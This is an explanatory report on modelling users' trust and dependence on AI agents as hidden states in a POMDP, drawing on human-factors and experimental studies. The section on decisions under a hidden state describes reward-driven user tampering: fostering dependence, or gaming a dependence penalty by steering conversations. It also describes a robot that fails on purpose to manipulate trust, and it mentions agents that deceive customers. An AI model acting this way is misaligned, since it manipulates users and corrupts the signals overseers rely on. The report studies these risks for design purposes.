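# Modelling user trust and dependence as hidden states inferred by an AI agent

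## Trust, reliance and dependence as things an agent cannot see

An AI agent that advises the same person week after week can change that person in ways it cannot observe directly. The person may come to trust the agent more than its accuracy warrants, or less, and may lose the habit of making decisions alone. One way to design for this is to treat the person's trust and dependence as hidden states, which are variables that affect what happens next but that the agent has to infer from behaviour. The mathematics comes largely from operations research, and much of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how pilots, plant operators and others work with machines.

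A user might consult a support chatbot every Sunday evening, describing the week's troubles, such as a quarrel with a manager or a lease up for renewal, and asking what to do. After six months the log holds about twenty-five conversations, all friendly and none alarming. The user could be someone who treats the chatbot as a handy second opinion and would hardly mind if it went offline, or someone who can no longer make a decision without it. The log doesn't show which, because the two differ in how they would manage a week without the chatbot, and no such week has occurred. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation records document what users say next but leave their private views and later decisions largely unobserved.

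### Three things that come apart

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (*Human Factors*, 2004), which describes it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and exposed to risk. In their model, people's beliefs about a machine affect their trust in it, trust affects what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour of acting on the agent's advice or leaving a task to it. An observer can see reliance, at least in principle, but has to infer trust. Many things besides trust also affect reliance, such as workload and self-confidence.

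Dependence is a lasting condition in which the user copes worse without the agent or finds it hard to go without it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, classifies 54 of its 695 incidents as dependence and describes it as forming through repeated use. In 49 of those 54 incidents, the agent had little autonomy, and repeated conversation was enough to create dependence.

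A user can have any one of the three without the other two:

- **Trust alone.** The user thinks highly of the chatbot but has had no time to open it for a month, and gets by. Lee and See describe machine operators in this position, who trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.
- **Reliance alone.** In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" and used it anyway when they got stuck at two in the morning and had nobody else to ask. A student who does this and would manage just as well with a tutor at nine is relying without trusting, and is not dependent.
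- **Dependence alone.** The weekly user discovers that the chatbot's advice was poor and stops using it. Trust and reliance have both gone, and the user still cannot decide about the lease.

There is some experimental evidence for the kind of loss in the last case. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems, some with an AI assistant in a sidebar, and then removed the assistant without warning for the final three. While they had the assistant, its users solved more problems than the control group, but on the final three they solved 57% against the control group's 74%. That gap probably overstates the effect, because the rule for excluding participants may have left more weak solvers in the AI group. In a second experiment, which screened everyone with a pretest, the gap shrank to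 71% against 77%. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the result shows an after-effect but leaves open whether a lasting condition follows. Anyone who watched only the assisted phase would have been misled into thinking that the assistant was making people better at fractions.

Heavy use is a poor guide to dependence for the same reason. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Their instructions for rating dependency are based on a single question, "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" Long conversations, frequent visits and a preference for the AI do not count. A user who would function normally without the AI is rated as not dependent at all, however much they use it. This seems the right test, but the weekly log does not show what happens when the AI is unavailable unless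 the user happens to mention it.

Researchers disagree on how close dependence comes to addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that the studies do not establish either true attachment to chatbots or a distinct behavioural addiction. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 called themselves dependent. Those 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales, which lean heavily on clinical ideas of addiction. Participants described constant use, handing over tasks for efficiency, and a sense that their own abilities were fading. The definition above fits that description, since it requires only that the person copes worse without the agent, not that they are addicted.

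### How much is too much

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is, and more trust is an improvement only up to that level. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust, and both cause problems. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

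Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both errors in the same people. Doctors worked through 30 diagnoses each. For every case they first decided alone, then saw the recommendation of a simulated AI assistant that was right 71% of the time, decided again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These are correlations, since the study didn't assign levels of trust, but they are consistent with the idea of calibration. An assistant designed to make doctors trust it as much as possible would have led them to reject fewer correct diagnoses but accept more wrong ones.

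The right level of trust therefore changes whenever the agent gets better or worse, and it can differ between tasks. A chatbot that gives good advice on tenancy law but poor advice on family quarrels deserves more trust on tenancy law.

Dependence has no such target. Some dependence is harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars and gains GPS, which they do not count as a loss of power over one's life. Most people depend on dozens of tools in this way. Dependence becomes a problem when the person needs the missing ability to judge their situation or act on their own values, or when the tool might fail, change or give bad advice and the person has no substitute. Forgetting how to draft a formal letter is probably harmless for the weekly user, but losing the ability to tell whether they want to keep their job is not. Past some point,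 more dependence is usually worse, but that point differs between people and between abilities.

### Harm that lies in no single message

This report calls miscalibrated trust and dependence relational harms because they arise from a person's dealings with an agent over time. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for damage to the user's ties with other people, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) treats emotional dependence as occurring alongside relational harm. The sense used here is wider, and includes a user whose friendships are intact but who cannot choose a flat without the chatbot.

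Harms of this kind build up. Ifländer and colleagues distinguish the harm that one bad reply can do from the harm that comes through prolonged exposure, where a reviewer may find no individual output to flag. In the weekly case, "I would renew the lease" is a good answer to a question about a lease, and the twenty-fifth verdict in a row is just as good, but by then the user may have stopped forming a view before asking. Picano and Niyato (2026) argue in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* that current safeguards, which filter reply by reply, may catch a harmful response but cannot determine whether a run of acceptable ones is moving a particular user towards a harmful state.

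Using AI can affect a person's loneliness even when the conversations aren't personal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most of them (84%) used AI chiefly for productivity. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. In their comments, participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. The researchers had to take the assistants away to find this effect, because inspecting the messages would not have revealed it.

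These harms also appear late. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some spoke with versions adjusted to be warm and to seek a relationship, others with cold and formal ones. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. That rise was driven by the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Sadness at parting is a sign of attachment and far from proof of harm, but the study found no offsetting benefit to participants' psychological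 or social health. An operator who had only the engagement ratings would have seen the appeal of the warm versions fading and missed the growing sadness.

### Decisions under a hidden state

To plan around a user's trust or dependence, an agent needs a model of how its replies affect the user over time. The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes it in a form that later work has widely followed. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The probabilities of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action, a condition called the Markov property. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σₜ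 γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t.

An MDP assumes that the agent always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption and gives the agent an observation, a clue whose probability depends on the state. The full model has seven parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the weekly case |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The conditions the world can be in | The user can decide alone, or cannot |
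| Actions, A | What the agent can do | Give a verdict, set out the options, ask the user to try first |
| Transitions, T(s′ \| s, a) | The probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a | How likely another verdict is to tip the user into dependence |
| Observations, Ω | The clues the agent can receive | The user's next message, or silence |
| Observation probabilities, O(o \| s′, a) | The probability of clue o after action a, when the new state is s′ | How often a dependent user writes "just tell me what to do" |
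| Reward, R(s, a) | The value of taking action a in state s | The user's problem solved, less any charge for harm |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much next year counts today |

The discount factor matters more than usual when harm is slow to appear. With weekly steps, a harm one year away keeps 59% of its weight in today's decision if γ = 0.99, but less than 0.5% if γ = 0.9, which is so little that the harm has almost no effect on the plan.

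Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief: a probability b(s) for every state s, given everything it has seen and done. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief is all the agent needs to remember, because the rest of the history adds no further information about the current state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent replaces b with a new belief b′:

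b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The agent uses the sum on the right to predict the user's state after the action, before taking the new observation into account. It then corrects the prediction by multiplying by O, which gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent finally rescales the results to add up to 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chatbot puts the probability that the user is dependent at 0.2, then delivers another verdict. If a verdict makes an independent user dependent with probability 0.1, and a dependent user recovers with probability 0.05, the predicted probability of dependence is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27. Next the user writes "just tell me what to do", which dependent users write in 60% of weeks and independent users in 30%. The correction gives 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.162 for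 dependence and 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.219 for independence. After rescaling, the probability of dependence is about 0.43.

If both users are equally likely to write each message in the earlier log, the correction step does nothing and only the prediction step changes the probability of dependence. With the same numbers and a verdict every week, that probability rises towards two thirds and stays there, whichever user is typing. The chatbot's fairly confident belief would come entirely from its designer's assumptions about how verdicts affect people.

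Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, asking the user to try first may help them recover, and it also reveals whether they can. Suppose the operator rewards the chatbot whenever the user comes back. If users who cannot decide alone come back more reliably, the policy with the highest expected reward may be one that makes users unable to decide alone, which the literature calls user tampering. Suppose instead that the operator penalises the chatbot for the user's estimated dependence, perhaps with a cap on the total. The penalty falls if the user recovers, but it can also fall while the user's condition stays the same, if the chatbot steers the conversation away from subjects where dependence shows or coaxes the user into phrasing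 that sounds independent. When an agent's reward depends directly or indirectly on a hidden state it tracks, the agent may gain by changing either the state or the estimate. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) gave a robot a POMDP with its human partner's trust as the hidden variable and a reward only for clearing a table well. The robot sometimes lowered an overtrusting partner's trust by failing on purpose with a plastic bottle, so that the partner would step in before it reached for the wine glass.

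## Modelling how trust and dependence change

A robot needs two models of its partner before it can plan to drop a bottle so that the partner will step in later. The first describes how the hidden state changes, such as how much trust the partner loses when the robot drops a bottle, and gives the transition probabilities T of the POMDP. The second describes how the state affects behaviour, such as how often a person with little trust steps in. It gives the observation probabilities O, which the agent uses to infer trust from behaviour. The designer of a weekly advice chatbot has to specify both models for trust and both for dependence.

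A person's next action could depend on their whole history with the agent, which keeps growing. Chen and colleagues assume that trust is a compact summary of that history, so their model predicts the same future behaviour for two people with the same level of trust, whatever happened before. This makes planning manageable, but it ignores differences that may matter. For example, two users may both trust a chatbot moderately, but one always has, while the other trusted it completely until it gave bad advice about a lease.

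### Trust on a seven-point scale

Chen and colleagues represented trust as a number θ between 1 and 7. Each event moves it according to a linear rule with some random variation:

θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑ θₜ + βₑ, σₑ)

Here N(μ, σ) is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is why statisticians call the model linear-Gaussian. The subscript e indicates whether the robot just succeeded, the robot failed, or the person intervened. Each combination of outcome and kind of object has its own coefficients.

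To fit the coefficients, the researchers recruited 231 people online, of whom 222 gave usable data. The task was to clear a table of three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. For each object, participants watched a video of the robot reaching for it, chose whether to let the robot continue or pick up the object themselves, and watched the result. They then answered the four questions in Muir's questionnaire, including how far they could count on the robot to do its job. The model treats the average answer as a noisy reading of θ. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it failed with high probability.

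Trust rose gradually as the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dipped slightly when participants intervened. The higher a person's trust, the further it fell after a failure and the less it gained from a success. A linear rule can reproduce this pattern if α is below 1. With invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.8 for a failure, a person at 6 drops by 1.6 to 4.4, while a person at 3 drops by only 0.4 to 2.6.

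The behaviour model has two steps. Trust first determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with object j:

b = S(γⱼ θ + ηⱼ), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

S maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γⱼ and ηⱼ are coefficients for that object. The person then weighs the reward for success, r_S, against the reward for failure, r_F, and lets the robot continue with probability S(b r_S + (1 − b) r_F). Intervening always earns nothing. In the experiment, the team gained 3 points if the robot moved the wine glass safely and lost 9 if the robot broke it. A person who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of success therefore lets it continue 86% of the time, and one who thinks it has a 50% chance does so only 5% of the time. For a plastic bottle, which earns 1 point if moved safely and loses none if dropped, they let the robot continue 71% and 62% of the time. An agent that wants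 to learn how far someone trusts it will therefore learn much more from their choices about the glass than about the bottle.

The evidence that trust improves the prediction of behaviour is weak. Chen and colleagues compared this model with one in which the person's estimate of the robot's chances never changes. The trust-based model had a log-likelihood of −153.37 and the trust-free model −156.40, which means the observed choices were about twenty times as probable under the trust-based model. But that model also has an extra coefficient for each of the three kinds of object. The Akaike information criterion, a common correction for extra coefficients, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each, which would cancel the gain almost exactly. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for modelling trust, and attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between participants.

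Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, later applied the seven-level scale to people in a self-driving car and used it to write requirements. For example, the driver's trust should never drop below 2 during the trip, and it should have at least an even chance of being 6 or higher on arrival.

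### Trust as a count of successes and failures

A linear rule has two awkward features. It can push trust past the ends of the scale, and the effect of an event depends only on the current level of trust, however long the person has known the agent. In their later tests, Chen and colleagues found that the same success raised trust more when it came early in the task. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that deals with both problems. It describes trust with a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β (unrelated to the coefficients above). The predicted level of trust is the mean:

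trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. The model is in effect a running tally of good and bad experiences, in which the two kinds can count for different amounts. One of Guo and Yang's illustrations uses wˢ = 20 and wᶠ = 50. With those weights and an invented starting point of α = 100 and β = 50, a short run looks like this:

| Event | α | β | Trust |
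|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Success | 140 | 50 | 0.74 |
| Failure | 140 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Success | 160 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Success | 180 | 100 | 0.64 |

The single failure lowers trust by 15 points on a scale of 100, and it takes seven successes in a row to make up for it. Later on, the same failure would lower trust by much less. After 40 successes and 10 failures from the same starting values, α is 900, β is 550 and trust is 0.62. One more failure then lowers trust by only 2 points.

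In this model, when trust is already very low, a success changes it more than another failure does, even if wᶠ is larger, because the failure can lower trust only slightly. The linear-Gaussian model has the same property.

If the agent's reliability r stays constant, trust settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

With weights of 20 and 50, an agent that is right 80% of the time ends up with a trust level of 0.62, and one that is right 90% of the time with 0.78. These levels alone don't show whether users trust the agent too little, because a trust rating is not a probability of success. To judge whether trust is calibrated using this model, a designer first has to decide which trust level corresponds to which reliability.

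Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones while checking images for threats, with help from an imperfect detector, and reported their trust after each trial. For most of them, wᶠ was larger than wˢ. The model predicted reported trust more closely than two earlier models did. However, Guo and Yang gave all three models only the robot's record of successes and failures, so one of the earlier models lacked the behavioural data it normally uses.

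The 2020 paper is the better source for implementing the model. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reuses the model, but its printed formula adds wˢ to α when performance p is 0 and wᶠ to β when p is 1. It also labels α as the accumulated negative experience and β as the positive. In the same paper, however, p = 1 means a correct recommendation, and people are more likely to follow the robot as α / (α + β) rises. Under the printed formula, a robot that was always right would therefore drive trust towards zero. In the original model, success adds wˢ to α, so both the conditions and the labels appear to be swapped, which is easy to miss because they are consistent with each other.

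The 2021 paper also shows that the robot's best strategy depends on the behaviour model. Guo and colleagues simulated people who follow the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and compared two assumptions about what they do otherwise. Under disuse, people ignore the robot and use their own judgement. Under reverse psychology, they do the opposite of what it recommends. The rule for how trust changes was the same in both cases, but manipulating the person's trust was worthwhile for the robot only under reverse psychology.

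### Dependence as a stock

Neither trust model fits dependence well. Dependence builds up through use, even if every answer is good, and the user may lose it again by going without the agent. Economists have a standard way to describe something like this, which is to treat a habit as a stock that use fills and time drains. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, write it as

sₜ₊₁ = ρ (sₜ + xₜ)

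where s is the habit stock, x is use during the period, and ρ is the share that survives into the next period. The behaviour model is that a larger stock leads to more use. The coefficient λ measures how much more.

They estimated both numbers from an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube on their phones. During those weeks, the bonus lowered use by 56 minutes a day. In the next three weeks, when there was no longer any payment, use was still 19 minutes lower, and in the three weeks after that it was 12 minutes lower. According to the model, the three effects are related as follows:

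19 = λρ × 56

12 = λρ × 19 + λρ² × 56

Dividing each equation by the effect before it and subtracting gives ρ = 12/19 − 19/56, or about 0.29. The unrounded data give ρ ≈ 0.30 and λ ≈ 1.15. The second equation also shows why habits last longer than ρ suggests. About half of the final 12 minutes is left over from the bonus period, and the other half comes from people using their phones less in the weeks after it, which kept the stock low. With no use, the stock would halve in about 12 days. If people keep using the apps as the model predicts, a change in the stock takes nearly five weeks to halve.

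Addiction, as Allcott and colleagues define it, includes a self-control problem as well as habit. People with this problem use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Letting another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own phones reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, without payment. With both habit and self-control included, the model attributes 31% of use to self-control problems. It also predicts that the effect of the limits will grow over time as the habit stock shrinks, but in the experiment the effect declined slightly. The researchers suggest that motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), also relies on field-experiment evidence.

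The experiment could not establish whether a larger habit stock makes people better or worse off, which is the main gap for a designer who wants to penalise an agent for causing dependence. The model has a term for this effect, but the data could not separate it from other influences on use. Habits can reflect learning or useful investment, and Allcott and colleagues stress that forming one is not irrational in itself. The habit stock therefore describes how use persists, and the designer needs other evidence to show harm.

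The form of the model carries over to chatbots, but the estimates do not. The nearest equivalent to the bonus experiment is the study in which Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after this period ended, participants reported using AI less than before. The usage records that some of them shared also showed a reduction, but it was not statistically significant, so there is little to estimate ρ from. There is also evidence that chatbots need not be especially habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants had a daily task of either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had carried on, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

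A chatbot also differs from a social media app in that how much is added to the stock depends on what the agent does, as well as on how long people use it. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the assistant. After it was removed, those who had asked for complete solutions gave up more often than those who had used it to aid their understanding or had not used it at all. Since participants chose how to use it, the people who asked for solutions may have been less persistent to begin with. If the effect is real, a verdict on the lease should add more to the stock than a list of options does, even if both take the same time to read. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions and weaker with the most extreme ones, so a designer can't assume that a warmer agent always adds more.

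The greater difficulty is telling habit from dependence. Milton and colleagues found that young adults who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often, but frequent use does not show how well someone would cope without the agent. The ability to cope needs a separate variable, which rises with practice and falls without it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) analyses a similar theoretical model, in which AI helps low-skilled junior researchers but stops them from learning by doing. AI can leave them worse off even if they do not adopt it, because resisting the temptation takes effort. Under other conditions, AI leads them to acquire more skill, so the direction of the effect is not certain in advance.

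### Influence that fades turn by turn

The same equation describes changes that happen within a single conversation. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how far such messages from either side made later ones more likely. Each path of influence has a hidden level z:

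zₜ = e^(−λ) (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

Here u counts the new delusional messages from the source of the influence, and λ is a decay rate (again, not the λ above). This is the habit stock with e^(−λ) in place of ρ. The behaviour model multiplies each level by a strength and adds the result to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion.

The four paths differ in strength and in how quickly their influence fades. The half-life counts turns of whichever party is being influenced:

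| Path of influence | Strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

For an average participant with no delusional messages so far, the model gives a probability of about 5% that the next message endorses a delusion. One endorsement by the chatbot raises this to about 8%, and the effect is mostly gone two turns later. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every turn, the effects accumulate and the probability levels off at about 11%. That figure excludes the influence of the user's own earlier messages, which would raise it further.

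A model without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted much worse, with a log-likelihood about 1,494 units lower. The two models of the table-clearing task differed by 3 units. The result shows only that delusional messages from the chatbot help to predict later ones from the user, and Mehta and colleagues note that an unobserved factor could be driving both. Their participants had donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so they do not represent users in general. The labels were also imperfect, as human raters agreed with the language model on about two thirds of the user messages it marked as delusional.

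In this model, the largest influence on average was that of the chatbot on its own later messages. An agent can observe its own messages directly, so part of what drives a user's hidden state may not be hidden from the agent. The model resets every level to zero when a new conversation begins, so it cannot represent anything that builds up across conversations. Its half-lives are a few turns at most, while those of the phone habit are measured in weeks. An agent that deals with the same person for months would need to model a slowly changing stock as well as the fast one.

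### How many numbers, and whether they are personal

Most of these models represent trust as a single number. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also does this, giving each simulated customer a trust level between 0 and 1. When a customer catches the agent lying, that level falls further if trust was high. Simulated customers who follow this rule are convenient for testing agents, but they cannot show whether real customers lose trust in the same way.

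Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a separate number for each of the robot's functions might be more accurate. If a chatbot is good on tenancy law but poor on family quarrels, a single number would average the two and be inaccurate for both. Dependence may also need more than one number. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion, and people who cannot stop asking questions. There is no obvious reason why these should build up or fade at the same rate.

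However, each extra number the agent tracks multiplies the possibilities its belief has to cover. Seven levels of trust give seven possibilities, but separate trust levels for three topics, plus seven levels of dependence, give 7⁴ = 2,401. The designer also has to use the same few conversations to estimate how every number changes. Trust and dependence need at least one number each, since a user can have either without the other. Tracking trust separately for each topic is worthwhile where the agent's reliability differs greatly between topics and users would act differently as a result.

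The designer must also decide whether everyone shares the same coefficients. Chen and colleagues used one set for all participants. Guo and Yang fitted the starting values of α and β and the two weights separately for each person, and found three types of people. Most behaved roughly as the model predicts, some had trust that swung widely from trial to trial, and four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout. A model with average coefficients would be wrong about those four on every trial. People also differ in how they respond to chatbots. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra et al., 2025) reports that perceived attachment varied with factors such as gender identity and previous AI use, and rose by 33 percentage points in the group that used AI.

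Fitting coefficients to one person requires data from that person. Guo and Yang start from the range of values found among earlier users, then adjust the coefficients each time the new user reports their trust, but not between reports. That seems a sensible compromise, because the model gives a usable prediction from the beginning and improves with more data about the person. But predictions became less accurate as reports grew rarer, and few people would want a chatbot to ask how much they trust it after every tenth answer.

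### Whether users see the outcome

Both trust models assume that people find out straight away whether the agent succeeded. This is reasonable when a robot picks up a wine glass, but much less so when an agent gives advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this immediate feedback.

The participants, mostly psychology undergraduates, answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the third of four experiments, the assistant argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about the question that the participant had answered correctly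 with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

With feedback, the assistant persuaded 67% of participants to give up their correct answer if the assistant had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make participants any more careful. The assistant persuaded 38% of them if it had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant.

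In the second experiment, which gave no one feedback, participants' willingness to follow the assistant was high from the first conversation and did not change systematically afterwards. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. Participants in that experiment rated the consistently wrong assistant as making more errors than the consistently right one, but followed its advice just as often in the final conversation. A questionnaire might therefore have shown a loss of confidence that did not affect what people did.

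The models need to run on the outcomes that the user has seen, not on the assistant's actual record. Suppose a user starts with α = 200 and β = 50, which gives a trust level of 0.80. In the Beta model, four failures with a weight of 50 each would lower the predicted trust level to 0.44, but a user who never learned of the failures would probably trust the assistant as much as before. If the user has seen no outcomes, neither count should change, which matches the flat pattern in the experiment without feedback.

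Many outcomes become known late or never. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment without knowing that the doctor has moved it. The person discovers the mistake only on arriving at the surgery. Someone who renews a lease on a chatbot's advice may not know for a year whether the decision was good, and even then the result will depend on much besides the advice. Guo and Yang leave delayed outcomes to future research, so designers have no tested way to decide how much weight to give them. Advice about a quarrel with a manager may never turn out clearly right or wrong. For a user who mostly asks about such things, initial trust may matter more than either model's account of how trust changes.

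## Estimating the hidden state from what users say and do

Once a designer has specified how the user's state changes and how it affects behaviour, the agent can infer the state from behaviour. The calculation is short, but finding observations that distinguish a dependent user from one who only seems dependent is much harder.

### One week's update

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the weekly advice chatbot starts with a probability of 0.20 that its user is dependent. Each week, 10% of non-dependent users become dependent and 5% of dependent users recover, so the predicted probability a week later is 0.27.

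This time, the user asks for reassurance before a small decision, such as whether to reply to the landlord today or tomorrow. Dependent users do this in 60% of weeks and other users in 20%. The full update looks like this:

| Step | Dependent | Not dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Prediction | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the request | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Prediction × probability of the request | 0.162 | 0.146 |
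| After rescaling | 0.53 | 0.47 |

One request roughly doubles the predicted probability of dependence. Without it, the probability would have fallen to 0.16. A second request the following week raises it to 0.78 and a third to 0.91, though all three messages are unremarkable.

That certainty depends on the assumed 60% and 20%. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifiers not to count requests for reassurance or permission as dependency. They count such requests as handing over a judgement, which they rate separately from needing the AI to be available. If they are right, the two probabilities should be closer together. With probabilities of 25% and 20%, for example, the same request would raise the probability of dependence from 0.27 to only 0.32.

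The starting probability is also hard to estimate. About a quarter of the young adults Milton and colleagues surveyed called themselves dependent, close to the 0.20 in the example. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that only about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things, and neither measures how well people cope without the chatbot.

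If the chatbot started from 0.15% and the user's state never changed, one request would raise the probability to 0.45%, and six in a row would raise it above 50%. With the weekly changes included, the starting figure hardly matters. If 10% of users become dependent each week, the probability rises from 0.15% to 10% in the first week, before the user has typed anything. If 5% of dependent users recover each week, the dependent share stays at 0.15% only if about one non-dependent user in 13,000 becomes dependent each week. A designer who uses a published base rate therefore has to check that the transition probabilities are consistent with it.

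### When a hard month looks like dependence

The example has only two states, but a user might also ask for reassurance because they are going through a hard month. When a parent is in hospital or their job is at risk, even small decisions can feel difficult. Such a user could manage without the chatbot and will probably stop asking when things improve.

Suppose the prediction for the week is 0.27 for dependence, 0.13 for a hard month and 0.60 for neither, and that users in a hard month also ask for reassurance in 60% of weeks. After one request, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.22 and 0.33. Further requests make "neither" less and less likely, but they don't help the chatbot choose between the other two. Leaving weekly transitions aside, the ratio of their probabilities changes as follows:

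b′(dependent) / b′(hard month) = [O(o | dependent) / O(o | hard month)] × b(dependent) / b(hard month)

The term in square brackets is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so the ratio stays where it started. If the user keeps asking, the belief settles at about two thirds for dependence and one third for a hard month, whichever is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind cannot solve it, because both explanations predict the same data.

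Suppose the designer assumes that a hard month ends with probability 0.25 each week, and dependence with probability 0.05. If nobody newly enters either state, each further week of requests multiplies the ratio in favour of dependence by 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.27. Over twelve weeks, the ratio grows by a factor of about 17. This whole factor comes from the designer's assumption about how long hard times last. A user with a long illness or a slow divorce would therefore look dependent to this chatbot, and nothing in the messages would correct the mistake.

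The two users need different treatment because reassurance is probably kind to the one with a parent in hospital but may make the dependent user's problem worse. A user can also be in both states at once, and a hard month may have started the dependence.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for emotional cues in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The cues included affectionate language, looking forward to the next conversation, and distress when the chatbot was unavailable. For most users the cues became less common over time or stayed level, but for a small group they appeared in a growing share of conversations. Phang and colleagues could not establish whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in those users' lives had caused the increase.

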